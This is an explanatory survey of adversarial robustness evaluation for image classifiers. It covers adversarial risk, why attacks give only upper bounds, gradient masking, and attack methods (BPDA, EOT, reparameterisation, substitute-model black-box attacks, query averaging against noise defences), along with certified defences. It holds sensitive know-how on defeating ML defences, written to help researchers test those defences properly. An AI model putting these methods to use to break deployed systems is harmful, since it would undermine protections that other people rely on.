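$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the adversarial risk, ρ, as the average loss under the most damaging allowed changes to the inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ρ is the error rate under a perfect attack, and 1 − ρ is the true robust accuracy.

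Because the formula averages over inputs, a good score can hide some very fragile inputs. To demonstrate this, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, selected 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all close to the boundary between two classes, and gave each the most likely wrong label. After adversarial training, they searched for small changes to these pictures that would bring back the original label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the planted pictures whose wrong label the model had learned, while an attack on ordinary pictures succeeded 36.82% of the time. This shows how far a small group can fall below the average, but it doesn't estimate how many ordinary pictures are fragile, because the planted pictures were chosen to be weak.

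### Why the maximum is hard to find

A few hundred or thousand test pictures are enough to estimate the average over inputs well, but finding the maximum for each picture is much harder. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 lets each take up to 17 settings, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Random sampling is a poor substitute for checking them all, because it can miss rare failures and an attacker needs only one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

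A cleverer search might avoid checking every picture, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that it always can. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied networks built from ReLU units, common components that replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within the budget is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but a method guaranteed to find one quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly and prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose adversarial examples are the puzzle's solutions, so any attack that always worked quickly could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

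Even approximating the size of the smallest successful change is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, when the budget limits the sum of all the changes, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln *n* unless P = NP, where *n* is the number of neurons.

The designer's problem appears harder still. A designer needs weights for which every allowed change to the input fails, while an attacker needs only one change that works. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such weights, even for a single input, belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe is harder than NP. They suggest this helps explain why attackers keep defeating new defences.

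That explanation is plausible but far from established. These results concern the hardest possible networks, and trained image classifiers may be much easier to analyse, as Marro and Lombardi's own experiments suggest. On small networks, where they could compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated it by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Ordinary attacks can therefore come close to the strongest possible attack, but there is no such check on large networks.

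### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In practice, researchers replace the maximum with whatever their attack finds. If *a*(*x*) is the picture that attack *a* produces from *x*, they measure

$$\hat\rho(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, a(x), y)\right] \le \rho(\theta)$$

The inequality holds because *a*(*x*) is one of the allowed pictures, so it can't do more damage than the worst of them. Apart from sampling error, the measured risk therefore can't exceed the true risk, and a score of 60% under attack means that the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. Testing more pictures reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct for an attack that misses the worst allowed picture.

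Uesato and colleagues call the risk measured with a given attack, ρ̂, a surrogate for the true risk ρ, and they call the gap ρ − ρ̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. A designer can improve the surrogate either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for this attack to find, and the reported score looks the same in both cases.

To find out which had happened, Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with stronger methods. One was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores alone, so it can work where a defence masks the computed gradient. SPSA nudges every colour value in the image up or down at random, then nudges them all the opposite way, compares the model's scores for the two resulting images, and averages many of these comparisons.

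| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the earlier kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, which moves pictures towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| A denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Projected gradient descent through denoiser and classifier together |
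| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the random choices |

The gradient-free attack broke only the first two defences. The others had usable gradients, but the earlier tests had not computed them through the complete system.

Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector that flags pictures to which a generative model assigns low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean pictures. When they changed the attack's objective to reward high probability as well as misclassification, the detector caught none of the resulting pictures.

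Adversarial training held up against SPSA, a gradient-free attack. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51% under SPSA and 47% under projected gradient descent, so SPSA was the slightly weaker attack. Uesato and colleagues had predicted that this defence would have low obscurity, because nothing in its design should hide adversarial examples from a gradient attack. They recommend that designers ask, before running any test, whether the planned attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them.

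### Combining attacks input by input

SPSA fooled the adversarially trained model on 0.2% of pictures where projected gradient descent had failed. Counting these pictures as errors too lowers the upper bound from 47% to about 46.8%.

Robust accuracy can be much lower against several attacks combined than against any one of them. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 5, and attack B on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, so reporting the two results separately would suggest that the model is 50% robust. But only images 9 and 10 survived both attacks, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

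In symbols, let *c*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the model still classifies input *x* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\, c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, c(a,x)$$

The middle term combines the attacks input by input, while the term on the right gives the score under the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the middle term, because a white-box attacker can try every attack on a private copy of the model and use whichever works on each picture. They concede that the two figures are often close in practice, as they were for SPSA and projected gradient descent.

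Reporting results this way also avoids unhelpful comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B. The designer can instead compare the defences by how many inputs survive every attack.

### What surviving an attack is worth

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, and how much depends on how often the same attack fails against defences that don't work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends starting an attack from several random points. Its reason, that "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness", is too strong if taken literally.

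The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one new defence in ten really works, and that a working defence survives every attack. Let π be this initial probability of 10%, and *q* the share of bad defences that survive a particular attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving defence works is

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

If the attack is so weak that 80% of bad defences survive it, the probability that the defence is good rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%. If only 10% of bad defences survive it, the probability rises to about 53%. A designer could describe either result as "our defence withstood the attack", but the first is almost no evidence that the defence is good.

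The result is used in the previous section's estimate, where the designers reported that an attack succeeded 99% of the time without the defence and 5% with it. If their 5% figure has a 12% chance of being right, the expected success rate against the defence is about 88%. If that chance is 53%, the expected rate is about 50%.

Running several weak attacks helps less than one might hope. If five attacks each miss 80% of bad defences, and their failures are independent, surviving all five raises the probability of a good defence to about 25%, still well below the probability after surviving the one strong attack. Real attacks are rarely independent. Carlini and colleagues note that two popular gradient attacks differ only in their random first step, so surviving the second adds little evidence once a defence has survived the first.

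The value of *q* also depends on what the designers did before the test. If they kept revising the defence until a particular attack failed, every bad defence that reaches publication will survive that attack. Then *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. The failure of the same attack might have been good evidence that a defence works if its designers had never used that attack.

### From white-box to black-box robustness

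A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, by querying a private copy of the model and ignoring its weights. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack. If a model's true robust accuracy against white-box attackers is 60%, it is at least 60% against black-box attackers with the same perturbation budget. A black-box attacker allowed larger perturbations could still do better.

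This reasoning applies to the best possible attacks, which may not be the ones a researcher ran. A gradient attack is only a stand-in for the best possible attack, so a designer who sees it fail can't conclude that black-box attacks will fail too.

Robustness against black-box attacks also does not imply robustness against white-box ones. The denoising network that Uesato and colleagues studied had won a defence competition against more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Its designers' "white-box" test used pictures made on the undefended classifier, and in Uesato and colleagues' replication the defended system classified 75% of such pictures correctly. But the denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who has it can treat it and the classifier as one longer network. Projected gradient descent on this combined network reduced accuracy to 0% within the same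 budget. The adversarial examples had always existed, but the earlier attackers had searched for them on a different model.

### Lower bounds from certified defences

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, which certified defences supply. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, so true robust accuracy can't be below it.

Jung and Szyller point out that a single adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 60%, since that figure already allows for failures. But one counterexample within the certified budget refutes a certificate.

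Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed one of the best-known methods. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that answers by vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
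3. Use the counts to compute *p*, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the answer for all changes smaller than *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The radius *R* is a limit on the distance between the original and altered pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

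The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the centre of the cloud, but most of the moved cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which original classifier would lose the most votes from this move. It is one whose classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the winning label's probability then falls to

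$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

The label keeps its majority as long as the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The argument assumes nothing about the original classifier, which can be any size. For example, if σ is 0.5 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, and at least 97.7% of noisy copies receive the winning label, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2 and the certified radius is about 1.0.

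Because the method estimates *p* from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each picture and used 100,000 noisy copies of it. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 of them takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A faster variant in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time by nearly a factor of ten.

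### Small budgets and lost accuracy

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one colour value by 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture, each value can change by about two-thirds of one level. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 37% of ImageNet pictures at this radius, with a classifier that got 57% right without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, they could certify 12%, with a classifier that got 44% right without an attack. Adding more noise to the pictures allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

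Certified accuracy at large radii has improved modestly since then. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images at a radius of 2.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% on ImageNet and 12.5% on CIFAR-10.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid sampling random noisy copies of the input. They build a network whose scores can change only by a limited amount for each unit of distance the input moves. If the winning label leads by more than the scores can change within the budget, no attack within that budget can alter the label. Their largest models have one to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1.0 they certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, fewer than smoothing had in 2019, but their guarantees are certain rather than statistical.

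Other researchers certify against a cap on the change to each colour value, the kind of budget that RobustBench uses. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined adversarial examples with a method that calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take across all allowed pictures. The table compares their results with those of Hu and colleagues. SortNet, an older network with a specialised design, had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison.

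| Source | Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per colour value | 79.21% | 65.08% |
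| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The 81.7% is impressive only for perturbations limited to a Euclidean distance of 36/255. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels moves the picture about twelve times as far. When each colour value can change by up to 8/255, SortNet's 40.39% is far below the 73.71% that the top RobustBench model scores under AutoAttack, though 73.71% is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy.

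Melis and colleagues' experiment shows what a designer gives up to get a proof. They first trained a "teacher" network by adversarial training, then used it to help train a certifiable "student" of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two compare as follows:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Upper bound (AutoAttack) | Lower bound (proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
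| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so even a perfect attack could lower the upper figure by less than one percentage point. The teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds, but that reflects the difficulty of the proof and does not mean the pictures are vulnerable. The teacher is probably the more robust network, given how well adversarial training has withstood years of attacks. Only the student has a guarantee, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures is nearly 20 percentage points lower.

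Carlini and colleagues also stress that certifying a set of test pictures proves nothing about other pictures, unlike a proof that a cryptographic algorithm is correct. A deployed system could certify each new picture as it arrives, but the certificate would guarantee only that nearby pictures receive the same label, and that label may be wrong.

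## Controlled comparisons: one defence under black-box and white-box attack

The best white-box attack does at least as much damage as the best black-box one, so researchers can check a white-box attack by comparing it with a black-box one. They attack the same defended model within the same budget, once using the model's gradient and once without it. If the attack without the gradient does more damage, something was wrong with the attack that used it.

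The usual cause is gradient masking.

### How a defence spoils the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of the fault, and found at least one of them in seven of the nine defences they examined:

- Shattered gradients: part of the defence has no gradient, or its computed gradient is wrong. Rounding has this effect, and so can numerical errors.
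- Stochastic gradients: the defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence runs a network many times in succession, feeding each output back in, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Gradient masking can also arise during training, as some of the experiments below show.

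### A worked example with rounding

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers and computes the score

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 2g(x_1) - g(x_2)$$

where *g* rounds a number to one decimal place. The classifier gives the correct label as long as the score is above zero. The input is (0.4, 0.7), so the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

Because of the rounding, the true gradient is zero for both numbers, and projected gradient descent stalls at a score of 0.1.

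BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) solves this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The gradient is now (2, −1), so the attacker lowers the first number and raises the second. This gives (0.3, 0.8) and a score of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the classifier gets the label wrong.

An attacker can find the same step without the defended model's gradient. The undefended version of this classifier has the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, whose gradient is also (2, −1). The step to (0.3, 0.8) therefore fools the undefended classifier, and it also fools the rounded one. An attacker who can only send queries could find the same point in at most four attempts by trying the corners of the budget, where the scores are 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2.

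Rounding gives this input some protection against smaller changes. With a budget of 0.04, the first number can only move between 0.36 and 0.44, which all round to 0.4, and the second always rounds to 0.7. Without rounding, the attacker could use the same budget to lower the score to −0.02. But the protection depends on where the input lies. If the first number had started at 0.36, a change of just over 0.01 would have made it round to 0.3 and lowered the score by 0.2.

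### BPDA on real defences

In the example, BPDA and the transfer attack take the same step because the gradient of the undefended score is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so it matters that BPDA keeps the defence in place when it computes the model's output. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the approximation to compute both the output and the gradient, which amounts to attacking a different model. This was many times less effective than BPDA against one defence and failed completely against another.

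With BPDA, the attacker can use any smooth function that resembles the awkward component, even if the component's output is very different from its input. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with changes of up to about 8/255. Their black-box test should have worried them, because pictures transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

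Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training gave 47% at the same budget, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues think this was because the designers had trained the model against their own, weaker attack. Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell from the reported 50% to 0%.

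### Averaging over random choices

The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If the defence applies a random transformation *t* to each picture, the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its transformations, but doesn't need to predict the next one. A picture that fools the model on average over many draws will usually fool it on a new draw.

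One example is the random resizing and padding of ImageNet pictures, which Uesato and colleagues also broke. Its designers' strongest attack, optimised over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the picture wrong all ten times. The designers' attack had fitted its pictures too closely to the few patterns it used.

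Averaging gradients over just ten draws per step was enough to reduce a defence that randomly switched off neurons to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Going around a long computation

Some defences clean a picture by running an optimisation loop before classifying it. To compute a gradient through the loop, the attacker multiplies together one factor for each round. Over fifty rounds, factors of 0.5 would shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and factors of 1.5 would multiply it by more than 600 million.

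Reparameterisation avoids the loop. Let *g* be the cleaning step and *f* the classifier. The attacker looks for a smooth function *h* whose outputs the cleaning step leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*. The attacker then writes the picture as *x* = *h*(*z*) and searches over *z* instead of *x*. Because cleaning would not change *h*(*z*), the attacker can drop *g* and compute the gradient of *f*(*h*(*z*)) directly.

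Defense-GAN protects a classifier of handwritten digits using a generative network that produces a digit from a code *z*. It replaces each input with the closest digit it can find among the network's possible outputs. Athalye and colleagues searched over codes and found digits that looked like the originals but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would return these digits unchanged, so the attack would succeed. The real defence searches imperfectly, so it altered the digits and the attack failed. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy.

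BPDA worked much better on PixelDefend, lowering its CIFAR-10 accuracy from the 46% its designers claimed to 9%. Uesato and colleagues had reached a similar 10% without gradients. Once the white-box attack had a usable gradient, it was no longer weaker than the black-box one.

### Substitute models

The earliest of the comparisons in this section comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees only the labels that the target gives and has no access to its training data. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target and builds adversarial examples on the substitute:

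1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for a label for each input.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by moving it in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for the target's label.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set, and repeat for several rounds.

In symbols, step 4 adds the point

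$$x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right)$$

where *O*(*x*) is the label from the target, *F* with that subscript is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size. These points tell the attacker where the target's answers change. When the researchers instead queried the target with random noise, the substitutes didn't learn to imitate it.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. They started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, which required 6,400 labels. The substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, against about 95% for the target, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it. With a substitute that started from 150 standard test digits, the figure was 84.24%. A substitute doesn't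 have to be very accurate, provided its answers change at roughly the same inputs as the target's. However, the changes to the images were large, at up to 30% of the range from black to white.

They then trained their own digit classifiers, using adversarial training on one-step examples as the defence. They attacked each classifier with the one-step fast gradient sign method, using the classifier's own gradient in one attack and a substitute model's gradient in the other.

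| Largest change in training | Largest change in the attack | Success with the model's own gradient | Success with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The model trained on smaller changes had masked gradients, so an attacker without access to its weights did much better than one who used them. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on larger changes prevents the black-box attack. The figures support this only for one-step attacks, since projected gradient descent defeated the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

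The same comparison revealed a weakness in defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient very small near the training examples. The one-step attack failed when it used the distilled model's own gradient, but it succeeded at every setting of the defence when it used the gradient of a substitute model, which had not been distilled and so still had usable gradients.

### When single-step training masks the gradient

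*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how adversarial training can mask gradients by itself. The developer trains the model to have a low loss on the examples that a one-step attack produces. The model can reach the same low loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each training picture, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction and the attack produces harmless examples.

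They tested two ImageNet networks that developers had trained this way. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/256. The table gives the share of pictures each network got wrong.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from an undefended network (Inception v4) | 36.3% | 31.0% |
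| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 58.3% | 41.6% |
| A random step, then one step using the network's own gradient | 64.8% | 37.5% |

The one-step white-box attack raised Inception v3's error by less than five percentage points, but the transferred attack raised it by more than 14. A tester who ran only the white-box attack would have thought the network was nearly immune.

The last attack in the table spends half its budget on a random move and then computes the gradient at the new point:

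$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\right)$$

Here 𝒩(0, *I*) is random noise and α is half of ε. The random step moves the attack out of the small region where the gradient is misleading. On Inception v3, the attack with this step did better than two full gradient steps, so the local gradient was a less useful direction than a random one. The best of 20 transferred attacks reached only 40.8%. The black-box attack had therefore outperformed a weak white-box attack, but not the stronger one that included the random step.

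Tramèr and colleagues found further signs of masking. They compared the directions of a one-step attack and a many-step attack, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the defended one. One-step examples built on the defended network were also weaker against other models. These examples raised the error of the undefended Inception v4 to 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the undefended Inception v3.

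The researchers who developed the defended Inception v3 knew that many-step attacks could fool it, but they expected it to resist black-box attackers because many-step examples transferred poorly between models. One-step examples transfer better, however, and the network was vulnerable to them. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) confirms that ordinary one-step training produces models that only appear robust. It proposes adding terms to the training loss that discourage masking, and reports that the resulting models also resist many-step attacks.

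### Nine defences against a black-box attacker

These experiments compared attacks on one or two defences at a time. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested how much nine recent defences improve on having no defence. Most had already been tested against white-box attacks, but against only weak black-box attacks or none. They rebuilt each defence, on the same type of network where possible, and attacked it with adversarial examples made on a substitute model.

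They used two kinds of attacker. One trained the substitute on the original data and labels, without querying the defence. The other, which they call adaptive, queried the defence to relabel the data and then extended the data by Papernot and colleagues' method. For each defence, they took the defended network's accuracy under attack and subtracted the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. They counted an input flagged as adversarial as a success for the defence.

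The table shows the results for an adaptive attacker who has all the training data and uses the method that worked best against the undefended networks. Those networks kept 25.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The table's figures are changes in percentage points from the undefended network.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-10, clean | Fashion-MNIST, under attack | Fashion-MNIST, clean |
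|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz (eight classifiers must agree, or the input is flagged) | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| Odds (flags inputs whose scores react oddly to noise) | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| BaRT (random image transformations, four-transformation version) | +18.4 | −17.7 | +27.3 | −10.6 |
| Feature distillation (specialised JPEG compression) | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| ComDefend (a network compresses and rebuilds the picture) | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
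| Distribution classifier (judges the outputs for many resized copies) | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Error-correcting codes (classes represented by codewords) | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ) | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its strongest outputs) | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points under every attack Mahmood and colleagues tried. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. These exceptions all lost a good deal of accuracy on clean images. Some defences did worse than having no defence. The researchers could not explain why ensemble diversity did poorly on CIFAR-10, especially as it slightly improved clean accuracy.

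They chose the 25-point threshold themselves, and they say they don't claim to have broken any defence. But the results do show that most of these defences performed poorly even under black-box attack. Odds is the clearest case of a defence that performed differently under the two kinds of attack. It gained almost 32 points on CIFAR-10 under black-box attack here, but earlier researchers had already used a white-box attack to expose the weakness of its statistical test.

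BUZz and Odds may have done well partly because the attack was limited. Both defences refuse to label inputs they flag, and the attacker discarded those inputs when training the substitute. The substitute therefore learned to imitate the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who also trained a substitute detector, like the "limited-knowledge" attacker of Carlini and Wagner, might do better.

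The amount of training data the attacker had also made a large difference. The undefended network's accuracy under attack was 79.3% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 59.7% with a quarter of them, and 25.9% with all of them. A designer who tested against the weakest of these attackers could have reported high accuracy without any defence.

### Training against transferred examples

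Some designers claim protection only against black-box attackers. This claim can be tested with an attacker who knows about the defence but lacks the weights, although the test does not show whether such protection is enough for a real product.

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training for this purpose. The developer trains the model partly on adversarial examples built on other, fixed networks. The model can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them. On Inception ResNet v2, the method reduced the error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The error on unaltered pictures was 20.2%. The method gave little protection against white-box attacks. Under many-step attacks and the attack with a random first step, networks trained this way did about as badly as networks trained on their own one-step examples.

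The model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% average accuracy against the other competitors' attacks. A denoising network won the final round, also with 95.3% average accuracy. Uesato and colleagues later broke this network with a white-box attack, but some of the competition's black-box attacks had already reduced its accuracy to as little as 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy made random changes to pictures before passing them to the ensemble-trained network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack.

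### Adding noise to every query

An attacker who relies on queries compares the scores of nearby pictures to find out which small changes help. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to every picture before classifying it, so that the attacker sees

$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - f(x + \nu v_2)$$

instead of *f*(*x* + μ*u*) − *f*(*x*). The attacker chooses the direction *u* and the step size μ, while the defender draws the noise *v*₁ and *v*₂ and sets its size ν. If ν is much larger than μ, the noise drowns the difference that the attacker wants to measure. Qin and colleagues claim protection against query attacks only, and leave transfer attacks to other defences.

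A white-box attacker can average the gradient over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing. A black-box attacker can send the same picture several times and average the answers. Averaging *M* answers shrinks the noise by a factor of √*M*, so ten answers cut it to about a third. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that this averaging requires too many queries.

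Whether averaging helps the attacker depends on the attack. Qin and colleagues limited attackers to 10,000 queries in total, so averaging left fewer steps for the search. Averaging ten answers lowered the failure rate of Square, an attack that tries random square patches, from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. It hardly helped NES, an attack that estimates the gradient, whose failure rate fell from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on ImageNet.

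The attacker can also take larger steps. When the step and the noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues say earlier work overlooked this and so overestimated how well small noise defends a model. Very large steps, however, make the search less accurate.

In their main comparison, they chose the step size and the amount of averaging that worked best for each of seven attacks. The table shows the success rate of the most effective attack in each case.

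| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, best attack | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 89.9% |
| Noise, after further training on noisy pictures | 92.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 52.4% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

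Noise alone barely reduced the success of an attacker who had prepared for it. It helped much more when combined with adversarial training, where it cut the best attack's success by more than 20 points on both datasets. Adversarially trained networks tolerate noise better, so the defender can add more of it.

Qin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that averaging has a limited effect. They prove an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages. But the actual error could be far below the bound, so this doesn't prove that the effect is limited.

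Designers have also tried adding noise inside the network instead of to the image. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging weakens such defences even when the attacker gets no extra queries, although noise inside the network was more robust than the alternatives. Mahmood and colleagues had left query-only attacks out of their study because even slight noise may deter them, but this now seems to overestimate how much protection noise gives.

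### Detecting suspicious queries

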